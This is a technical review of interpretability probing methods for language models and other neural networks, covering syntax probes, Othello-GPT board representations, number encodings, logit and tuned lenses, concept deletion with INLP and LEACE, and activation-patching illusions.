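They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, each made of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena.

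Agarwal and colleagues used the structural probe, a variant with an orthogonal matrix, and a head-word probe that predicts each word's parent. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted the layer 0 vector from each representation. Then they fitted a regression with one data point per model:

accuracy on minimal pairs = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

They also trained a control probe to predict something other than syntax, namely how far apart the GloVe vectors of two words are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. The table gives the p-value for β₁, corrected for the number of phenomena in the last two columns. Anaphor agreement is the match between a word such as "herself" and the noun it refers to, and irregular forms include "broke" and "broken".

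| Probe | All pairs | Anaphor agreement | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.117 | 0.019 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.157 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Head word | 0.998 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Control | 0.165 | 1.0 | 0.009 |

No syntax probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. Even on subject–verb agreement, where a parse tree should help, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant. Anaphor agreement was the only phenomenon that any syntax probe predicted.

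Agarwal and colleagues call the structural probe's one success, on anaphor agreement, likely spurious because the control probe can produce a similar fit. But the control produced that fit on irregular forms. It explained almost none of the variation in anaphor agreement, and the structural probe remained significant there when they added the control to the regression (p = 0.040). The control gives reason for caution, since it shows that a probe without syntax can correlate with accuracy on a grammar test, but it doesn't explain the anaphor result. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that accuracy on the anaphor pairs may be too close to its ceiling for the correlation to mean much.

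The lack of an overall correlation doesn't show that any particular model lacks trees. Suppose all 32 models represent trees and use them to choose verb forms. Their accuracy could still differ because some handle rare words better, and their probe scores could differ because some store the trees in a form that suits a linear probe. If these differences are unrelated, the correlation across models is zero even though every model uses its trees.

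With 32 models, the study could also miss a real correlation. The reported fit for the structural probe implies a correlation of about 0.28 with overall accuracy. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.57, and it should be wider because many of the models come from the same families. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one. An intervention on a single model could also reveal an effect that a comparison between models misses. The negative finding therefore leaves open whether models use the probed representations, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it "preempts" this question.

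Their comparisons within each model answer part of this objection. For four difficult sets, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model got that pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe finds 60% of the links and the model gets 60% of the pairs right, they will agree on

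0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of pairs even if the two are unrelated. The observed agreement is therefore close to what chance would give.

They also compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs a model got right with its scores on sentences from pairs the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right. This test is weak where models do well, since a model with 97% accuracy has only 30 wrong answers in a set. It also counts every link in the sentence, including many unrelated to the grammatical contrast.

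Both the correlation across models and the within-model results suggest that these probe scores predict little about a model's grammatical choices. The within-model results are the better evidence, but they don't show whether the model lacks a parse tree or the probe fails to read it. When the probe fails to link "guests" to "donate", the model may still represent the link in a form that a squared distance can't capture.

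## When does a probe miss structure that is there?

It is hard to check whether a grammar probe has missed something stored in another form, because nobody knows what the right form would be. The case is clearer for a network trained on a board game, where a linear probe failed but researchers later found the form in which a linear probe succeeds.

### Black and white squares in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a row between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of squares played, such as A4, with no information about the board, the rules or the colours.

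The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A version trained without any game that opened on C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network wasn't just recalling games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and MLP probes did well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs", depending on whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

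| Study | Labels | Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | MLP | 1.7 | 25.4 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | MLP | 1.3 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.4 | 63.0 |

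With the new labels, a linear probe beat the MLP probes, with an error of 0.4%. The untrained baseline's 63.0% error is not a very useful comparison, because always answering "empty" would be wrong only about 47% of the time. But 0.4% is also far below the 38.2% error that Nanda and colleagues got by choosing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game.

When classifying squares as black or white, the linear probes had probably learned which squares were occupied but little about the colour of the pieces on them. Whether someone has played on a square is a linear function of the list of moves, and about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes' actual errors were close to this, at 20.4% and 25.0%.

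### Why the labels mattered

Let o be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then c = o × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white.

| Owner, o | Turn, t | Colour, c |
|---|---|---|
| mine, 1 | black's, 1 | black, 1 |
| theirs, −1 | white's, −1 | black, 1 |
| mine, 1 | white's, −1 | white, −1 |
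| theirs, −1 | black's, 1 | white, −1 |

These are the four corners of the square again, with opposite corners sharing a label. No linear probe can classify all four correctly in this exclusive-or pattern.

If the network stores o and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read each of them but not their product, while an MLP probe can compute the product. That would explain the MLP's low error on colours, but it would also mean that the MLP computed part of the structure that Li and colleagues attributed to the network's representation.

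Other evidence suggests that the network represents ownership. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the label comparison and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

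Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of black and white as labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions". Those categories are obvious to someone looking at a board, but the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves can use one set of computations for both if it tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move. They also imagine a neuron in a physics model whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe would fail to predict distance but succeed on squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on what the researcher chooses to predict.

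### Numbers on a line

Research on numbers went through a similar revision. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition questions with two- to ten-digit numbers. They trained a linear regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from its hidden state. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number.

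A high correlation is easy to get on this scale. Numbers of two to ten digits span about 30 doublings, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe with a typical error of 0.1 would be wrong by about 7%, yet its R² would be

1 − (0.1/8.6)² ≈ 0.9999.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an MLP probe with 256 hidden units. It had no clear advantage over a linear probe, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. They mention a stronger nonlinear encoding as one possible reason for the imprecision, and the MLP result doesn't rule that out, because the MLP had roughly a million weights to fit and only about 7,200 training examples. It also had to output a single estimate of the number's size, which may be hard to compute if the model stores digits.

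### Numbers on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes language models make in arithmetic. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. We would expect this pattern if the model handles digits separately.

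They therefore trained a circular probe for each digit. In base b, the target for digit t is a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

The probe is a linear map from the representation to two numbers, and the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. With b = 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0.

A regression on the digit's value fails with this arrangement even if the points are perfectly placed. The best linear prediction from the two coordinates is

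4.5 − cos(36t°) − 3.08 sin(36t°).

It gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. Its R² is 0.63, although the point determines the digit exactly. But a linear probe with ten outputs, one per digit, can get every digit right. For a point (x, y), let its score for digit k be

cos(36k°)x + sin(36k°)y = cos(36(t − k)°).

If a model represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on a circle, the cosine of the angle between the represented digit and a candidate is 1 for the correct digit and at most 0.81 for any other. A probe can therefore identify the digit by choosing the candidate with the highest cosine, without an MLP. Linear regression fails because it has to turn positions on a circle into positions on a line. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports poor results for linear regression on the digits of three-digit sums, while the other probes it tested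 recovered them accurately in deeper layers.

Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. From the fourth layer on, the probes recovered all the base-10 digits of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than 20%. Probes that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions recovered it less than 1% of the time.

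Noise can explain that last result. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.62 apart if there are ten but only 0.003 apart if there are 2,000. Random errors of 0.05 would rarely change a digit in the first case but would hide the exact number in the second. Levy and Geva similarly suggest that models may store digits separately because small errors in a calculation then leave each digit intact.

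### Probes built for waves

As a number increases, its position on a circle repeats, so each coordinate follows a wave. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for a code made of many waves with different periods. They applied it to the input embeddings (layer 0) of models that use one token for each number from 0 to 999.

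There is only one such vector per number, which is a problem for an ordinary classifier. If 42 isn't in the training data, the classifier has no examples from which to learn the weights for "42". Kadlčík and colleagues solved this by giving each number i a fixed code sᵢ, a list of sines and cosines calculated from i. For an embedding x, the score for number i is

(W_out sᵢ) · (W_in x)

where W_in and W_out are learned matrices. Training on other numbers teaches the probe how to match codes to embeddings, and the formula then supplies the code for 42.

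The probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out numbers in nearly all the models. It consistently beat regressions on the number or its logarithm, as well as a similar probe that used binary codes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on real embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so the waves built into the probe can't produce this accuracy unless the embeddings have matching structure.

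The probe did badly on only one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, while OLMo 2 1B, a smaller model in the same family, got 22.21% and 28.08% wrong. OLMo 2 32B must represent numbers precisely somewhere, so the low score shows only that its embeddings don't have the form the probe assumes.

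Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the approach to hidden layers, with a probe that learns the frequency of each wave. In most of the models and layers they tested, it identified more than 90% of numbers in ordinary text. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text. A researcher who tested only the probes trained on arithmetic could have wrongly concluded that ordinary text produces no precise number representations.

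### Reading predictions from middle layers

A language model already contains a linear map, the unembedding matrix W_U, that turns its final representation into logits, the pre-softmax scores for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this map to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, a method known as the logit lens.

The idea makes sense because each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives:

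final representation = h_ℓ + the updates from all later layers

The logit lens sets those updates to zero:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. It needs no training, so it can't learn anything from the data. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several other models.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, examined failures of the logit lens. On one prompt, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo, it also systematically favoured some tokens. For most layers, its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's final one by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. For comparison,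 the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later updates may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out shifts every prediction. Layers may also represent the same thing along different directions. If a middle layer stored evidence for "Paris" in entry 1 and the last layer stored it in entry 2, W_U would look for it in the wrong place. The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

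tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's final predictions rather than the words that came next in the text. It was much less biased than the logit lens and came much closer to the final output on every model they tested.

### What the learned map adds

The tuned lens is a trained probe, so its predictions may partly reflect what it learned. Belrose and colleagues argue that their training target prevents the lens from learning more than the model has learned. This answers one concern well, because training doesn't reward the lens for predicting a word that the model would not predict. But training does reward it for predicting the result of later layers before the model has computed it.

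Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a middle layer represents "Texas" but not yet "Austin". If "Austin" often follows "Texas" in the training text, the tuned lens's map for that layer, A_ℓ, can learn to turn "Texas" into "Austin". The lens would then show "Austin" at a layer where the model has only computed the state.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. In one layer of Pythia-410M, the directions whose removal most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89). But the check could not detect the shortcut in this example, because both the lens and the model depend on the Texas direction.

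*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a task has unspoken intermediate steps, and that even the logit lens was more useful for inspecting those steps. Barez and colleagues also warn that the learned maps may hide intermediate computation.

The study's alternative is the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained map with an average of derivatives:

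J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Each derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ changes the final representation at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged these derivatives over 1,000 prompts to get J_ℓ, then applied W_U. J_ℓ is not trained to match the output, so no training objective pushes it toward learning shortcuts from data. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

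This lens also misses structure. In another test, Claude had to continue a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. It did so correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Claude was asked for the part of speech. The model was using grammatical information that the lens did not show. The lens can display only what the model is disposed to put into words, one token at a time.

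The choice of tool can also reverse a conclusion about how a model represents numbers. Štefánik and colleagues took numbers that span several tokens and tried to recover the earlier tokens from the model's representation of the last one. Their wave probe recovered the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, which does little to make it preserve information about previous ones, so its result alone would wrongly suggest that the model quickly loses information about the digits.

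### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A low score is better evidence that a property is absent if the same kind of probe has found that property elsewhere. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained circular probes on the number embeddings of two small models to predict a number's last digit. Accuracy was 84% for a model trained to add nine-digit numbers but 11% for one trained to add three-digit numbers, where guessing gives 10%. An independent analysis of the second model's embeddings also found no sign of periodic patterns. These results are good evidence that the second model doesn't arrange last digits in a circle, though its embeddings could still encode the last digit in another form.

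The comparison can also be made within one network. Near the end of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes became less accurate, and the network often computed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first decoded the whole board correctly. The same probes decoded the board almost perfectly earlier in the game, so their general form can't be the problem. Nanda and colleagues leave the cause open. The network may need less of the board when few squares are left, or it may use simpler rules because it tracks the board poorly.

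Some failures come from the probe's design. Štefánik and colleagues tested their probe on the days of the week and the months, training it on all but one item and testing it on the one left out. It failed only on the first item in each list, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December instead, so the weakness was in how the probe handles zero, the value that represents the first position.

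It therefore helps to try several kinds of probe, including ones flexible enough to find the property if it is there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations, although the logit lens can't read the task from them. It then tries a tuned lens that can rescale each entry of a vector but can't mix entries. The failure of such a limited lens is a weaker negative result, not a stronger one as the paper argues, because a lens that can mix entries might still succeed.

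The amount of training data matters even when the probe has the right form. Suppose two classes differ along a single direction in d dimensions, with each class average a distance m from the midpoint, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that estimates the direction from the class averages of n examples has an accuracy of about

Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With m = 1 and d = 4,096, perfect knowledge of the direction would give 84% accuracy. The estimated direction gives about 56% with 100 examples, 67% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000. With 100 examples, a researcher could easily mistake a real linear feature for chance. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples would show whether it was still rising.

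A probe can also miss structure because it is applied to the wrong layer or token, so a low score at one location is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Levy and Geva left out the first three layers because a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a long number. In Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, the first layer mainly reflected how many digits a number had, while layer 10 gave much better estimates of its value.

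### Should researchers expect linear encodings?

The usual argument for linear encodings is that much of a transformer reads representations through linear maps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) formalizes this argument as a theorem. If a component reads a feature as a weighted sum w · h of the representation h, then two representations that give the same result can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component therefore reads the feature only from the part of h that lies along w, and this direction is the same in every context.

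The proof is sound, but the theorem largely assumes linearity. It applies only to features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable, which by definition a linear map can recover. The theorem is informative about next-token predictions, because the unembedding matrix is linear, but it doesn't show that colour in Othello, or truth, must be linear in a middle layer. Each transformer layer also contains an MLP, which can compute an exclusive-or from its inputs just as an MLP probe can.

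In one of their own experiments, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding matrix. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20%. In some runs with different random seeds, the network arranged its embeddings in circles and the linear probe succeeded. Training can therefore lead to a linear encoding when the architecture doesn't require one, but it doesn't always.

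Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain the success of linear probes through a particular structure. They point out that a plain sum of concept vectors can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. In a tensor product representation, each item has a vector f, each position has a vector r, and the representation is a sum of products:

h = f₂r₁ᵀ + f₁r₂ᵀ + f₇r₃ᵀ

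Here f₂ is the vector for the digit 2 and r₁ is the vector for first position. If the position vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u with r₁ᵀu = 1 and r₂ᵀu = r₃ᵀu = 0. Multiplying h by u then gives f₂, the item in first position, and a linear probe can do this because the multiplication is linear in h.

Zhang and McCoy fitted such structures to small recurrent networks and to language models reading sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The fitted structures explained more than 60% of the variance in the language models' hidden states, and linear probes calculated from the structures performed about as well as trained ones. The sentences all had the same form, so it is less clear how well the structures describe hidden states for ordinary text.

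Even if the theory is right, it implies only that a linear probe can read each item in its position, not that it can read every relation between items. For example, if each digit in a sequence can be only 0 or 1, determining whether the first two are equal is another exclusive-or problem.

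## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can have the right form, good controls and matched data, and still decode a property that doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers test for this by training models on tasks that don't require the property and checking whether a probe can still decode it, or by intervening on a representation and observing what happens to the output.

### Decoding a property the model never needed

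Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, a task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered a large dataset to keep only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model predict the answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on equally many ordinary pairs, then trained MLP probes to predict the tense of new sentences from each model's sentence vectors. They ran the same experiment on pairs with singular subjects and on pairs with singular objects.

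The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network, where guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Starting word vectors | Property varied | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | GloVe | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | GloVe | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | GloVe | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the readable information came from the GloVe vectors, but the probes still did better than chance without them. Memorised words can't explain this, because the probes' training and test sentences had different target words. The control was imperfect because the rules that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

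In a more controlled experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about it. Like an untrained network, a trained recurrent network passes on much of its input by default, and nothing in this task pushed it to discard the c.

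### Deleting a property one direction at a time

If a model relies on a property, deleting that property from its representations should make its output worse. A common way of deleting is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove gender from word vectors. A linear probe with weights w reads only the part of h that lies along w. Subtracting that part gives

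h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

and w · h′ is 0 for every h, so the probe no longer works. The full procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract the part of every representation that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because many directions carry some information about the property. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, much as an MLP can classify the corners of the square.

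### What BERT loses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to delete grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then had BERT predict words from the result. Any deletion can do damage, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. (The reasoning-type study used random shifts for the same purpose.)

The table gives accuracies as percentages. BERT's input included the word it had to identify, and it identified 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

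| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words correct, property deleted | Words correct, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
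| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe reads well but BERT seems to use little. When BERT can see the word it is predicting, it does slightly better with the boundaries deleted. When it has to infer a hidden word from context, deleting them lowers its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions, so it may still use them to some extent.

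Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation close to zero (0.09, p = 0.871) between probe accuracy and effect on word prediction, and conclude that probe accuracy does not indicate importance. Six properties are too few to support this conclusion, because a rank correlation across six items has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation also depends on whether probe accuracy is compared with a baseline. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but it is only 7 points above the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If we rank the properties by their lead over that baseline, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy becomes 0.77. That isn't significant either, and it arises partly because INLP deletes more directions for properties with more classes.

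Deleting coarse tags from one layer at a time, with the word hidden, gives better evidence that what a probe can read can differ from what the model uses. Deletion hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, whereas probes read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. Deletion also removed less than it appeared to. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the tags from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, because enough information had survived for those layers to rebuild the tags.

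### What else the deletion takes away

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* argues that probes are a poor guide to what to remove from a representation when removing a property, because they tend to use features correlated with that property. This can happen even when the property has its own entries in the representation that are enough for perfect accuracy, because a probe trained to keep examples far from its decision boundary may still use other entries.

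Four points are enough to show this. The sign of each point's first entry represents a person's profession, and the sign of its second entry represents their gender.

| Person | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| D | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender probe that reads only the second entry classifies everyone correctly, but A and C are just 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies everyone correctly, and everyone is √2 (about 1.41) away from its boundary. Training for the widest margin therefore gives the equal-weight probe. Deleting that probe's direction leaves A and C at the same point, although they have different professions, while the gender of B and D is as clear as before.

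If deleting the gender directions also removes information about profession, a model that used only profession would get worse, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used gender. Deleting random directions doesn't expose the mistake, because a random direction is unlikely to carry much information about profession. The paper also proves that further rounds of deletion keep shrinking the representations and can eventually destroy all the information in them.

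BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment with two methods that remove less. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had proposed it for removing gender from word vectors. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives the percentage of words BERT named correctly after each deletion, with the result for deleting random directions in brackets.

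| Method | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repeat, INLP had to remove 779 directions to delete dependency labels and 765 to delete fine tags. Removing that many random directions did more harm than deleting the property, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses either one. Mean projection had to remove only 41 and 45 directions. Removing that many at random did almost no harm, but deleting the property still lowered performance by 15 and 29 points. BERT's last layer does seem to use these properties, but much less than the original drops of more than 80 points implied.

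Correlated features are still a problem, because mean projection deletes every average difference between nouns and other words, including differences in features that only tend to go with being a noun. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output step, accuracy reached about 97%. That result fits their view that mean projection is precise, but the labels might also have made up for the loss of a correlated feature.

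### Replacing a value instead of deleting it

An intervention can also change a property to another value, such as by making a singular subject plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT with sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The interventions were meant to alter the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the nearer noun ("keys"). Separate validation probes read both properties after each intervention.

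Completeness is how closely the validation probe's output matches the intended one: certainty about the new value after a replacement, or an even split after a deletion. Selectivity here means how little the other property changed, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. Reliability combines the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer.

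| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletion, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletion, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each representation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Any gap between the two methods' results therefore mainly reflects this difference in how they use the classifiers. Nonlinear replacement was the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three, though no method did well in every layer.

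The low scores for deletion may partly come from the measurement. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like a representation with number deleted. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe assigned one answer a probability of about 83% on average. A probe that assigned 83% to "plural" for every sentence would give the same score, even if the representation held no information about the subject's number. But the model's later layers were never trained on such altered representations either, which is a good reason to prefer replacement.

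Deleting information may have no effect even when the model uses that information, because the model may have another copy. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used a sparse autoencoder to find 15 features in GPT-2 small that each respond strongly to one name. Deleting a feature reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name, but with all 15 deleted, the model was still right on 98% of prompts that asked for the recipient of a gift. The 15 features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the rest could also have encoded the names.

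### A patch that works through a dormant path

Activation patching avoids inventing new values. A researcher runs the model on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes another input. If the output changes to suit the first input, the activation presumably carried the relevant information. Subspace patching inserts only the part along a chosen direction v, of length 1:

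patched h = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first entry plus 2 times the second plus the third. Only the third entry carries x to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always 0.

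The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the disconnected and dormant entries. Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although the third entry, which carries the number, is still 1. Replacing both of the first two entries with their values at x = 5 would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

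Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which one of two people gives something and the model has to name the other. Their patch was meant to make the model treat the names as if they had come in the opposite order. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect. They applied it to layer 8's output representation and to the MLP inside that layer, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task.

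| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A single direction in the MLP had a large effect on the output, although the whole activation had none. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Three quarters of this MLP's dimensions are disconnected from the output in this way, so training can easily find a direction that includes some of them. When tested the same way, the direction in the layer's output didn't have this problem.

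Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, they apply it to the third entry, v = (0, 0, 1). The part of v that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. But subspace patching requires a vector of length 1, and when this part is rescaled to that length, patching moves the output to 5 and the third entry passes. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with one output, only one direction can affect that output. So in this network the check doesn't reject the good direction, but it can't distinguish it from the bad one. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the example is weak evidence about how the check performs there.

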